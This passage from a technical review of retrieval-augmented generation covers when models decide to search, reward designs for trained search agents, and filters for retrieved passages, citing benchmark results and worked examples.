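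*Decide Then Retrieve* reports a similar result for a trigger based on token probabilities. Its complete system raised average EM over five test sets from 35.8 to 37.9 with Qwen2.5-7B and from 38.8 to 40.3 with the 72B model. But the system also searches twice, once with the question and once with a passage the model writes, and keeps the documents closest to both. When Chen, Qi and colleagues switched off the trigger and kept this double search, average EM fell by only 0.03 points for the smaller model and 0.43 for the larger one, so nearly all of the smaller model's improvement came from better retrieval.

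The small average changes again combine gains and losses. On TriviaQA, the trigger raised the 72B model's score from 64.6 to 66.2. A looser threshold, which triggered a search for only 54% of the questions, raised it to 67.2. On HotpotQA, the trigger lowered the 7B model's score from 37.3 to 36.5.

Searching less often does not always reduce computation. Using stated confidence to decide when to search reduced the number of retrieved passages by 20.4% compared with constant retrieval but increased the number of tokens by 28.2%, because every searched question needs a draft as well as a final answer. If a draft uses as many tokens as an answer without retrieval (529) and a call with passages uses 1,202, the system saves tokens only when it searches for fewer than about 56% of questions. In Sah and colleagues' test, it searched for 79% on average. A signal that needs no draft, such as popularity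 or UAR's classifiers, avoids these extra tokens.

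## Models trained to decide when to search

FLARE, DRAGIN and the once-per-question triggers all use a rule outside the model to decide when to search. A developer can instead train the model to request searches in the text it writes. Jiang and colleagues tried to get this behaviour from a prompt alone, but their prompted version of FLARE did worse than the version that uses a threshold. Training works better, but the model learns whatever its training examples or rewards favour, and these don't always favour searching only when necessary.

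### Self-RAG: tokens that request and grade passages

*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) added four kinds of token to the vocabulary of Llama 2. The first comes before a sentence and indicates whether to search, not search, or continue with the passages already retrieved. The other three record whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the new sentence fully, partly or not at all, and how useful the response is on a scale of 1 to 5.

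To teach the model these tokens, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 label 4,000 to 20,000 examples of each kind, then trained a smaller critic model to imitate its labels. The critic added tokens, along with retrieved passages, to 150,000 pairs of instructions and answers. The final model learned from this annotated text by ordinary next-token prediction, so it doesn't need the critic to answer questions.

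When the model calls for a search, it drafts a sentence from each of several passages and ranks the drafts by

score = p + 1.0 × relevance + 1.0 × support + 0.5 × usefulness

where p is the draft's probability and each grade is the probability of the best value for that token. Suppose two drafts both have relevance 0.9 and usefulness 0.6. One has a probability of 0.8 but support of only 0.3, and scores 2.3. The other has a probability of 0.5 and support of 0.9, and wins with 2.6. FLARE has no such check on its rewritten sentences.

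The benefit was much larger for faithfulness than for accuracy. On ASQA, the 7B model scored 30.0 for correctness, slightly below the 31.0 of a Llama 2 model trained on the same data without the special tokens or passages. But the passages it cited fully supported its statements far more often, with a citation precision of 66.9% compared with 5.0%. This may be partly because the comparison model never learned to cite. The 7B model was also more accurate on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, scoring 54.9% against 48.7%.

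Self-RAG still uses a threshold, and in most experiments it searched when the token calling for a search had a probability above 0.2. On ASQA the threshold was 0, so that every sentence could have a source. A weakness of the training labels is that GPT-4 judged whether documents would help with a request, not whether Llama 2 already knew the answer. The model therefore learned which kinds of request tend to need a search rather than what it doesn't know.

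### Search-R1: learning from the final answer

Reinforcement learning needs no label for each decision. The model tries a question and receives a reward, and training makes the text of successful attempts more probable. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied this to Qwen2.5 models with a prompt that allows any number of searches. Whenever the model writes a query between two search tags, the program runs it and inserts the top three passages, and the model continues reasoning. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise.

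The training update skips the tokens of retrieved passages because the model did not write them. Without this masking, average EM over seven test sets fell from 43.1 to 34.3 with the 7B base model. Retrieving five passages per search instead of three also lowered the average, to 40.0. Jin and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant text, which may make the model less likely to use what it retrieves.

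Single retrieval scored 30.4 with a model of the same size, but that model had not been trained on these questions. A fairer comparison is a model that Jin and colleagues trained in the same way but without a search engine, which scored 27.6. With a 3B base model, Search-R1 beat single retrieval by only 3.3 points. *ReSearch* (2025) trains models similarly, also without examples of reasoning to imitate.

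### What the reward does not penalise

In one example from Jin and colleagues, the trained model has to name the birthplace, city and state, of the singer behind a perfume called Curious. It goes through these steps:

1. It searches for information about the fragrance and finds that the singer is Britney Spears.
2. It searches for her birthplace and finds McComb, Mississippi.
3. It searches for the location of McComb, Mississippi.
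4. It answers "McComb, Mississippi", which is correct.

The query for the third search already contained the state, and the model then wrote that the previous search had provided the state, though Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as verification of the model's conclusion. In another of their examples, the model wrote after two searches that Chris Jericho and Gary Barlow were both musicians. This answered the question, but the model searched twice more.

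During training, an episode with the needless third search gets the same reward as one without it. In GRPO, one of the two algorithms Jin and colleagues used, the model makes several attempts at a question, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model makes five attempts. Three give the right answer, McComb, one after two searches, one after three, and one from parametric knowledge without searching. The other two mistake the singer for Beyoncé and answer Houston. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49. All three correct attempts get an advantage of 0.4 / 0.49, or about 0.82, and the wrong ones get −1.22.

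Training therefore reinforces the useless query along with the useful ones. It also reinforces the answer that no passage supported, and would reinforce false reasoning that happened to lead to the right town. Since this reward doesn't penalize searches, and searching sometimes helps, a model that always searches does well under it.

In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked how a model's searching changed as they trained it with an answer-only reward. By step 50, the model searched in almost every attempt. The share of searches made after it already had enough evidence kept rising and approached 50%. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) lists other faults in agents trained this way, including repeated queries, malformed queries and failures to search at all. It reports lower accuracy in attempts with these faults, though hard questions could cause both the faults and the wrong answers.

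### Over-searching on questions with no answer

Needless searches do more harm when a question has no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, by researchers at Apple and Duke University, tested this with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions concern unknown facts ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), contain a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or omit necessary context ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). The researchers matched them with answerable questions of similar length and meaning. They ran nine models on the set with and without a Wikipedia search tool, allowing up to ten searches per question, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the responses. The study measured accuracy and abstention but not faithfulness.

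With search, mean accuracy on answerable questions rose 13.3 percentage points, from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct abstention on unanswerable ones fell 7.0 points, from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper reports these as relative changes of 24.0% and 12.8%.

One small model accounts for much of the loss. Hermes3-3B abstained correctly on 60.8% of unanswerable questions without search and only 27.5% with it. The average rate for the other eight models fell by 2.5 points, from 52.7% to 50.2%, although Kimi-K2 improved slightly. (The nine scores without search average 53.6%, not the 54.7% the paper reports, so the overall loss is probably closer to six points.) All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. Most of them answered about half of the unanswerable questions even without a search tool, which was a larger problem than the decline with search.

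To compare costs, the study defines tokens per correct answer as the total cost of all questions divided by the number of correct responses, counting a correct abstention as correct. The cost of one question is

cost = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches

If a model writes 300 tokens, reads 4,000 and searches twice, the cost is 300 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,300, because each token read counts as a quarter of a token written and each search counts as 500. If it does this for each of two questions and gets one right, the cost per correct answer is 4,600. The weight of 500 per search looks too low. The paper bases it on prices of $5 per thousand searches and $0.60 per million output tokens, which make one search cost as much as about 8,300 output tokens.

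The table shows how the results changed as the researchers raised the maximum number of search turns for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19. Overall accuracy is the average of accuracy on answerable questions and the rate of correct abstention on unanswerable ones.

| Maximum search turns | Overall accuracy | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.40 | 722 |
| 1 | 59.85 | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.85 | 4,661 |
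| 7 | 60.70 | 6,510 |
| 19 | 60.05 | 9,120 |

From 3 to 19 turns, the cost nearly doubled, overall accuracy fell slightly, and correct abstention fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. Accuracy on answerable questions peaked at around seven turns. The trend is more reliable than the costs, because they are several times higher than the 1,020 in the paper's main results for o4-mini with up to ten searches.

Noisy retrieval mainly made the models search more. When the researchers replaced Wikipedia with a web collection that excluded it, six models averaged 2,607 tokens per correct answer, up from 733. Their accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, and abstention hardly changed. Live web search gave the best accuracy (72.3%) but the lowest abstention (46.5%).

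The content of the passages affected abstention far more. When every relevant document retrieved for an unanswerable question seemed to support some answer, the models abstained 16% to 20% of the time. When all of them indicated that the question had no answer, the models abstained 89% to 99% of the time. Such documents are rare because people seldom write about questions that nobody can answer.

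The researchers tried four remedies on the same six models.

| Remedy | Correct answers | Correct abstentions | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 50.2 | 733 |
| Instruction that abstaining is acceptable | 69.9 | 60.2 | 555 |
| Examples of good abstentions | 69.6 | 63.4 | 584 |
| Model first judges whether the question is answerable | 69.9 | 61.5 | 664 |
| Documents saying there is no answer, added to the collection | 70.9 | 53.8 | 736 |

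The paper concludes that none of these corrects the models' inability to search rationally. But adding examples to the prompt raised abstention by 13.2 points while lowering accuracy by only 1.8. The gain in abstention is several times the loss that search had caused in these six models, so a better prompt may help more with unanswerable questions than fewer searches would.

### Rewards that take searching into account

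Tang and colleagues tried penalising each search by a fixed amount. Accuracy was lower than with the answer-only reward, and training collapsed at around step 250 as the model stopped making searches it needed. A fixed penalty favours guessing, because a lucky guess gets a higher reward than a correct answer that took two searches. The right number of searches also changes during training. The share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

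Tang and colleagues' method, SAAS, tests the model's knowledge during training. For each question, the model makes one group of attempts with search disabled and another with it enabled. If enough attempts without search succeed, every search incurs a penalty α. If none of them succeeds but some attempts with search do, only searches beyond the smallest number used in any correct attempt incur α. The penalties apply only to fully correct answers, and only after accuracy has stopped improving under the reward without penalties. One weakness is that a single lucky guess made without searching, in the group with search enabled, lowers that smallest number to zero, so necessary searches count as redundant.

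With a 7B model, SAAS averaged 48.7% accuracy and 0.97 searches per question. HiPRAG, which uses a judge model to identify unnecessary and missing searches, scored 49.8% but made 2.19 searches per question. Search-R1 scored 42.9% with 1.25 searches per question.

Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRAG*, bring the model's uncertainty into the reward. Before each decision, they ask the model in a separate pass whether it can answer confidently, and calculate a belief score, P(Yes) − P(No). A decision is consistent if the model answers when the score is positive or searches when it is negative. The reward is

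R = correct × (1 + 0.1 × share of consistent decisions)

where "correct" is 1 or 0, so that a wrong answer earns nothing however consistent the decisions were. Each decision also starts with a randomly proposed action, which the model has to evaluate before choosing.

With a 3B model, MetaRAG had an exact-match score of 41.7 with 1.60 searches per question, compared with 33.6 and 2.45 for Search-R1. Without the consistency term, which is its uncertainty signal, MetaRAG scored 41.9 with 2.14 searches, so the signal reduced searches by a quarter but did not improve accuracy. These baselines are not comparable between papers. For the 7B version of Search-R1 on the same seven test sets, Qi and colleagues report 2.61 searches per question, while Tang and colleagues report 1.25.

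Wu and colleagues included their measure of query confidence in the reward for their training method, β-GRPO. The model receives a reward of 1 only if its answer is correct and every token in its queries has a probability of at least 0.4. A 3B Search-R1 model trained further with this reward reached an average EM of 34.4, compared with 30.9 when trained further with the ordinary reward. Errors in steps without a search fell from 42.0% to 34.7%, while needless searches barely changed (21.1% to 19.9%). When they used the reward from the start of training, the model did not learn to search effectively.

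Some training rewards encourage more searches. *LexiHorizon* (2026) adds a bonus that grows with the number of tool calls, up to 30, if the answer earns some credit. The rationale is that a keyword search may need several phrasings to find the evidence. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists two other systems, ReZero and Pangu DeepDiver, that reward retries or extra searches.

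The table shows these rewards for the fragrance question, assuming the answer is fully correct, no correct attempt used fewer than two searches, all query tokens were above β-GRPO's threshold, and MetaRAG's belief score turned positive after the second search.

| Reward | Two searches | Three searches |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed penalty per search | 1 − 2α | 1 − 3α |
| SAAS | 1 | 1 − α |
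| MetaRAG | 1.1 | 1.075 |
| β-GRPO | 1 | 1 |
| LexiHorizon | 1 plus a bonus | 1 plus a larger bonus |

None of these rewards encourages the model to admit failure. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its ReSearch version on 80 multi-hop questions, telling both that they could answer "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, correct answers rose from 33 to 41, "I don't know" answers fell from 15 to 3, and wrong answers rose from 32 to 36 (counts calculated from the reported percentages). The sample is small, but the fall in "I don't know" answers is too large to be chance.

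Liu and colleagues then gave half a point for "I don't know" whenever none of the model's attempts at a question was correct. The model learned to give up on hard questions, which limited its accuracy. Their final method mostly withholds this reward until accuracy stops improving, and also on questions where the model is still trying many different answers.

### Rewards for faithful reasoning

A trained search agent can also write reasoning that the passages it retrieved do not support. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, check three things in each attempt: whether the reasoning justifies the next query, whether the reasoning after a search is grounded in the retrieved passages, and whether the final answer follows from the last piece of reasoning. Only the second check compares the model's text with its sources.

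Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often their reasoning is grounded in the retrieved passages. Two versions of Search-R1 had EM scores of 48.0 and 48.8 on Natural Questions, but a judge model found the reasoning grounded 68.5% of the time for the first version and 24.1% for the second. A second automatic scorer gave 71.2% and 33.9%, so the gap does not depend on one judge. The final answer appeared in the reasoning just before it in 80.8% of cases for the first version and 3.2% for the second. An answer can still match a passage when the reasoning omits it, but users can learn almost nothing from the second version's reasoning when they check an answer.

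Better search behaviour does not guarantee grounded reasoning. The 7B version of DeSA, which *Beyond Outcome Reward* proposes to correct faulty searching, scored 46.8 on exact match, but its reasoning was grounded in the retrieved passages only 25.5% of the time.

Xu and colleagues' method, VERITAS, adds these faithfulness checks to the reward during training. The resulting model reasoned about 14% more faithfully from the retrieved passages than a comparable Search-R1 model, and its accuracy also rose. This is some of the most direct evidence that training can improve faithfulness and accuracy together, although the reward resembles the measure used to evaluate the method.

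### Uncertainty in reasoning models and agents

Other researchers leave the reasoning model unchanged and train a separate trigger. Reasoning models write chains of 12,000 to 25,000 tokens before answering, according to Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*. Searching after every sentence would be slow, and FLARE's trigger does not work where a provider hides token probabilities. Their system, ReaLM-Retrieve, splits the chain into logical steps averaging 127 tokens and gives each an uncertainty score from three signals:

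- the model's stated confidence that its current conclusion is correct
- how ambiguous or sparse the collection's coverage of the names in the step is
- for important steps, whether three alternative continuations agree

A small network uses this score and the search history to decide whether to search. Guo and colleagues train it with a reward equal to the answer's F1 minus penalties for the number of searches and the time they take. On MuSiQue, the system scored 71.2 F1 with 1.8 searches per question, while IRCoT, which searches after every sentence, scored 65.4 F1 with 3.4 searches. They measured accuracy but did not measure faithfulness.

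Some models cannot report their confidence partway through a chain of reasoning, so Guo and colleagues trained a separate predictor to use instead. It predicts whether the next step will revise, contradict or cast doubt on the current one, so it cannot learn to detect errors that the model never flags.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent's confidence can be well calibrated at each step without indicating how likely the whole task is to succeed. Suppose an agent takes two steps, each with an 80% chance of being right. Both steps are right 64% of the time if the errors are independent, 80% if they always occur together, and 60% if they never do. Errors in a search agent tend to be linked because, for example, a wrong name in the first step goes into the next query.

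Lin and colleagues also tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averages over all steps also hid overconfidence late in the task, so a threshold tuned on those averages could let the agent stop searching too soon.

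## Filtering retrieved passages before the model reads them

A RAG system normally puts everything the retriever returns into the prompt, whether a threshold or a trained model triggered the search. A filter first removes passages, sentences or even single tokens that seem unlikely to help, so that less of the prompt can mislead the model. Self-RAG's passage grades and SeaKR's ranking by uncertainty do part of this job, but most filters are separate components that a developer can add to an existing system.

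### Distracting passages

To measure how distracting a passage is, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave a model a question and one passage that did not contain the answer. They told the model to answer from the passage, or to write "NO-RESPONSE" if it could not. The distracting effect of a passage p on a question q is

DE(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

A passage that leaves the model 90% likely to decline scores 0.1. The model may ignore the instruction and answer from parametric knowledge, which raises the score, so the researchers used scores only to compare passages for the same question.

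Such passages mislead in several ways. A model asked when Abraham Lincoln was born may answer with the birth date of his son Robert. Other passages mention a wrong answer but deny it or mark it as uncertain. Others describe a different situation, such as ancient Roman customs when the question is about modern anniversary gifts.

Amiraz and colleagues found that the higher a retriever ranked an irrelevant passage, the more it distracted the model. The pattern held for all seven models they tested, which had 3 to 70 billion parameters. Adding a reranker made the irrelevant passages near the top even more distracting. They suggest that irrelevant passages reach the top by misleading the retriever, and that such passages tend to mislead the model too. Rerankers also move useful passages up, so this does not make them harmful overall. But the pattern makes filtering difficult, because a filter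 that favours passages similar to the question will keep the most distracting irrelevant ones.

A distracting passage lowered accuracy even when the prompt also contained a passage with the answer, and the more distracting it was, the more accuracy fell.

### Random passages

Passages unrelated to the question seem to be much less harmful than related ones that lack the answer. Cuconasu (2024) reported in *The Power of Noise* that adding random documents to the prompt raised accuracy by up to 35%, while highly ranked documents without the answer lowered it. If random text helped in general, a filter that removed every irrelevant passage could lower accuracy.

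Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, repeated the experiment and found the same effect under the original conditions, which were restrictive. The models were Llama 2 and MPT, compressed to 4-bit precision, and they received the prompt without the chat format that Llama-2-chat expects. The prompt asked for at most five tokens, and the system cut off every answer after 15 tokens.

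The researchers then tried newer models (Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon3 and Qwen2.5) with chat formatting, looser instructions and answers of up to 100 tokens. Accuracy without the random documents rose, and the benefit of adding them disappeared for several models and shrank substantially for Llama 3. Many of the errors were truncated or malformed answers, so the random text may partly have compensated for a poor setup. Amiraz and colleagues, including Cuconasu, describe the 2024 result more modestly, as showing that random passages do not degrade answers. On this evidence, removing random passages mainly saves tokens, and a filter has to remove distracting ones to improve accuracy.

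### Classifiers and entailment checks

The simplest filter is a classifier that takes the question and one passage and predicts whether the passage helps. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to do this for medical questions. Their system retrieves 256 passages, drops those the classifier rejects, and gives the answering model the highest-ranked of the rest, up to 32 in the main tests. If the classifier rejects every passage, the model answers without any.

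A stricter filter, the entailment check, keeps passages only if they entail the model's answer to the question, meaning that the answer must be true if the passages are. In the version that Ori Yoran and colleagues described in 2023, the model first answers with the passages in its prompt, and a smaller model judges whether they entail that answer. If they do not, the system discards them and uses the answer the model gives without passages. This kept bad passages from lowering accuracy, but it also discarded relevant ones.

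Yoran and colleagues therefore also trained the answering model on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages, so that it would learn to ignore the irrelevant ones. Amiraz and colleagues later found that training on irrelevant but highly distracting passages gave up to 7.5% higher accuracy than training on conventional RAG data.

Answering without passages can protect accuracy, but at a cost to faithfulness, because the answer then has no source.

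### Searching again when the passages are poor

Corrective RAG (CRAG), which Shi-Qi Yan and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for better passages instead. A small trained model scores each passage, and two thresholds turn the scores into one of three grades for the whole set:

- **Correct:** at least one passage scores above the upper threshold. The system cuts the passages into short strips and drops the irrelevant strips.
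- **Incorrect:** every passage scores below the lower threshold. The system drops them all and searches the web.
- **Ambiguous:** the scores meet neither condition. The system combines the trimmed passages with web results.

CRAG grades retrieval as "correct" if at least one passage is good, so on a two-hop question it may stop searching with only half of the evidence.

*FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) uses a checklist to avoid this. After a language model removes irrelevant passages, the system lists the facts needed to answer the question and marks those that the remaining passages confirm. For a question about an Oscar-winning film by the director of *Inception*, the list would include the director's name and the award. The system then writes new queries for the missing facts and repeats the process for up to three rounds, adding to the evidence each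 time.

FAIR-RAG scored 45.3 F1 on HotpotQA, compared with 37.0 for the best competing method. A version that did not vary the size of its models scored 39.8 with one round of searching and 44.7 with three. These scores do not separate the effect of the filter from that of the extra searches.

### Keeping only the useful sentences

A passage often contains one useful sentence among several useless ones. FilCo, a method that Zhiruo Wang and colleagues published in 2023, filters individual sentences. To create training data, it selects sentences that contain the reference answer, share words with the text of the example, or make the model more likely to produce that answer. These tests require the answer, so they can't be used on a user's question. FilCo therefore trains a second model on the selected sentences to do the filtering using only the question and passages.

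*SKILL-RAG* (Isoda, 2026) replaces the reference answer with the model's own judgement of whether it knows the answer. The model is trained to reply either "Yes, I know", followed by an answer, or "No, I don't know". The reward depends on how often the model answered the question correctly in earlier samples. If it was right nine times out of ten, "Yes" with a correct answer earns 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 and "No" earns −0.8. "Yes" with a wrong answer always earns −1.

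The filter then tests each sentence by calculating

gain = ln( P(Yes | sentence, question) / P(Yes | question) )

and keeps the sentence if the gain is positive. Suppose the model is 40% likely to say "Yes" to the question alone. A sentence that raises this to 70% has a gain of 0.56 and stays. One that lowers it to 35% has a gain of −0.13 and goes. If every sentence fails, only the question is left.

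As with SeaKR, a false sentence can pass this test if it makes the model more confident. Judging each sentence separately also removes its context. Leung and colleagues' retriever missed a passage that called the Philippines only "the country", and unclear references like this will be more common when filtering sentences than when filtering passages.

Isoda compared several methods on the same models, and the table shows their accuracy with Qwen3-8B. SelfAware includes unanswerable questions, and TruthfulQA covers subjects on which models often give false answers.

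| Method | TriviaQA | SelfAware | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 64.8 | 54.2 | 47.1 | 35.0 |
| Single retrieval | 70.7 | 58.1 | 53.0 | 41.3 |
| FilCo | 72.0 | 58.9 | 53.2 | 40.8 |
| CRAG | 71.8 | 58.4 | 54.1 | 40.5 |
| SKILL-RAG | 73.0 | 59.3 | 54.0 | 41.9 |
| SeaKR | 72.7 | 59.5 | 53.5 | 42.0 |
| Self-RAG | 73.3 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 41.7 |

Retrieval raised accuracy by 3.9 to 6.3 points, and the three filters changed it by a further −0.8 to +2.3 points. SKILL-RAG came first in none of the eight combinations of model and test set, although Isoda writes that it outperforms strong baselines on all datasets. Its gains over single retrieval were slightly larger with the older Llama-2-7B, at 1.0 to 2.6 points.

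### Weighting tokens inside the model

ReFilter, from Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *ReFilter*, does not put passages in the prompt at all. A separate encoder turns each token of the top three passages into a list of numbers. For each token, a gate compares this list with the language model's hidden state and produces a value between 0 and 1. ReFilter multiplies this value by a second factor, μ, to get the token's weight:

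weight = μ × σ(w · [c; h] + a)

Here c is the passage token, h is the hidden state at the end of the input, w and a are learned, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The factor μ is also learned, but it has no fixed range and depends only on the token's position, so it can, for example, favour the top-ranked passage. ReFilter sums the weighted tokens, rescales the sum and adds it to the model's hidden state in the last few layers, leaving the language model itself unchanged.

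ReFilter reduces the influence of tokens without dropping any, so it never has to handle an empty set of passages. But the published formula rescales the weighted sum to a standard size before adding it, so halving every weight would change almost nothing. When all three passages are useless, the model still receives a full-strength signal from them.

With Llama-3-8B, ReFilter averaged 35.1 F1 over four test sets, 2.4 points more than the best competing method. With Qwen2.5-14B it scored 35.6, compared with 33.3 without retrieval. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the gate lowered the score by only 0.8 points, while removing the "token-level importance mask" lowered it by 3.0. If that mask is the positional factor μ, most of the benefit came from learning where useful text tends to appear, and little from judging its content.

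### The cost of losing a needed passage

Every filter sometimes discards a passage needed for the answer, and the chance of losing at least one grows with the number of passages needed. If a filter keeps each needed passage with probability r, and its errors are independent, it keeps all n of them with probability rⁿ. With r = 0.8, a filter keeps both passages for a two-hop question 64% of the time, and all four passages for a four-hop question in MuSiQue 41% of the time.

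An invented example shows when this outweighs the benefit. Suppose the retriever has found everything needed, and the model answers correctly 70% of the time with distracting passages in the prompt, 90% without them, and 30% when a needed passage is missing. If the filter removes all distracting passages and has r = 0.8, accuracy is

- one-hop: 0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 30% = 78%
- two-hop: 0.64 × 90% + 0.36 × 30% = 68.4%

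The filter adds 8 points on one-hop questions and subtracts 1.6 on two-hop questions. To break even, it needs an r of at least 0.67 on one-hop questions and 0.82 on two-hop questions.

Errors are rarely independent in practice. If the filter always kept or lost both passages together, it would keep the pair 80% of the time. But in multi-hop questions, one passage is usually harder to recognise than the other, like the page on Gianni Versace's death in the Versus example. If r is 0.95 for the easier page and 0.65 for the harder one, the average is still 0.8, but the chance of keeping both is 62%. FAIR-RAG can use its checklist to search again for a lost passage, which a filter that runs once cannot do.

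The filter loses fewer facts when the collection repeats them. If two passages state each fact, the filter loses a given fact only when it drops both passages, which happens 4% of the time at r = 0.8. It then keeps both facts in 92% of cases.

Real filters can make much larger errors than these. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) reports a multi-hop question on which a quality check triggered a clean-up step that removed 14 of the 15 retrieved chunks, including supporting evidence.

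### The expert evaluation of medical RAG

Kim and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence of how irrelevant passages affect long answers. They had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answer 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with and without 16 retrieved passages. Eighteen medical experts, from students to clinical fellows, made 80,482 judgements using a list of 1,924 facts that good answers had to contain. A passage counted as relevant if it at least partly supported one of the facts for its question.

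Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passages. With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers without a factual error fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, Llama used passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy.

With retrieval, the models also omitted facts that they had included without it. Among required facts that no passage supported, Llama's answers covered 46.7% without retrieval and only 39.4% with it. GPT-4o's coverage fell less, from 58.1% to 56.4%. Irrelevant passages can therefore displace parametric knowledge even when they add no false statements to the answer.

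The researchers trained their filter on 3,200 of the expert labels, each covering one question and one passage. They scored it by F1, which here combines the share of relevant passages it keeps with the share of kept passages that are relevant. The filter reached 0.623 in cross-validation. GPT-4o, a larger general model, scored 0.442 with instructions alone, lower than untrained Llama-3.1-8B at 0.521. Even 0.623 is modest, since a filter would get about that score if it kept 62% of the relevant passages and 62% of the passages it kept were relevant.

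Kim and colleagues combined the filter with a system that searches with the model's own reasoning and answer instead of the question, much as FLARE searches with a draft. As with FLARE, a wrong draft can misdirect the search. In one case the model's initial reasoning pointed to parvovirus, and the search found nothing on the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis. The table shows average accuracy on 2,374 new questions from five medical test sets.

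| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 53.9 | 66.0 |
| Single retrieval | 56.0 | 66.7 |
| Single retrieval with filter | 57.8 | 67.0 |
| New query | 58.7 | 68.4 |
| New query with filter | 60.5 | 68.6 |

The filter added 1.8 points for the smaller model with either query. For the larger model, it added 0.3 points with one query and 0.2 with the other, which is too little to distinguish from chance. The new query helped both models more than the filter did.

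Experts checked the 8B model's answers to published clinical cases to see whether the sources improved too. With the new query and the filter, the share of cited passages that were relevant rose from 49.0% to 63.7% in 27 cases. The share of true statements rose from 87.4% to 91.1% in 45 cases, although this increase could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

Neither figure measures faithfulness, because the experts did not check whether each passage supported the statement that cited it. They judged statements against medical knowledge and passages against the list of required facts. More than a third of the cited passages were still irrelevant, so a doctor checking the sources would often find nothing useful.

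### Effects on faithfulness in 122 pipelines

Levy and colleagues measured faithfulness using the RAGAS score, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. They divided a RAG system into eight stages, with two to five options for each, and measured faithfulness for a sample of 122 combinations on 56 questions each. Three stages made a significant difference to faithfulness. The table gives the average score for each option across all settings of the other stages.

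| Stage | Option | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Checking step | None | 0.691 |
| | CRAG | 0.692 |
| | Self-RAG | 0.760 |
| | Speculative RAG | 0.811 |
| Query | The question itself | 0.778 |
| | A more general question first | 0.781 |
| | Split into sub-questions | 0.645 |
| Compression | None | 0.775 |
| | LLMLingua | 0.702 |

Of the two options closest to filtering, CRAG's grading did not change faithfulness, and LLMLingua, which shortens passages by deleting tokens, lowered it. The most faithful option was Speculative RAG, in which one model drafts several answers from different groups of passages and another picks the best-supported draft. The choice of embedding model, which mattered most for finding the right documents, had almost no effect on faithfulness.

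Across 113 configurations, faithfulness had a correlation of −0.01 with NDCG@10, which measures how close to the top of the results the relevant documents appear. Seven configurations combined strong retrieval with weak faithfulness, and six did the reverse. A near-zero correlation is plausible because an answer can follow an irrelevant passage closely or ignore a relevant one.

This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because Levy and colleagues measured retrieval on 93 questions and faithfulness on 56 questions from a partly different group of test sets. It therefore does not show whether better retrieval for a given question makes the answer more faithful. The RAGAS scores are also noisy, which would pull any real correlation towards zero. They agreed well with two human annotators on 50 answers (correlations of 0.83 and 0.77), but only moderately with Claude Opus 4.7 on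 220 (0.44). Still, the result rules out choosing a pipeline by its retrieval score and expecting faithful answers.

The way the model writes its answer can also be mistaken for an effect of filtering. In a separate test on 43 questions, CRAG scored 0.867 for faithfulness with web search and 0.750 without it. When the answers were rewritten from the same passages with one common prompt, CRAG scored lower with web search (0.595) than without it (0.726).

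The gap between the study's recommended pipelines also shrank. With their own prompts, a pipeline with three rounds of verification scored 0.911 and a simpler one scored 0.739. With a common prompt and the passages each had retrieved, they scored 0.765 and 0.758. Nearly all of the lead therefore came from the prompt or the verification rather than from better passages.

### Stronger models

A 2026 revision of the medical study also tested newer models. The table gives average accuracy on the same 2,374 questions, with models ordered by their accuracy without retrieval. The last column shows results with both the new query and the filter.

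| Model | No retrieval | Single retrieval | New query with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | 56.0 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2 | 69.9 | 73.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4 | 70.3 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1 | 70.7 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3 | 75.6 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | 76.2 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 81.5 |

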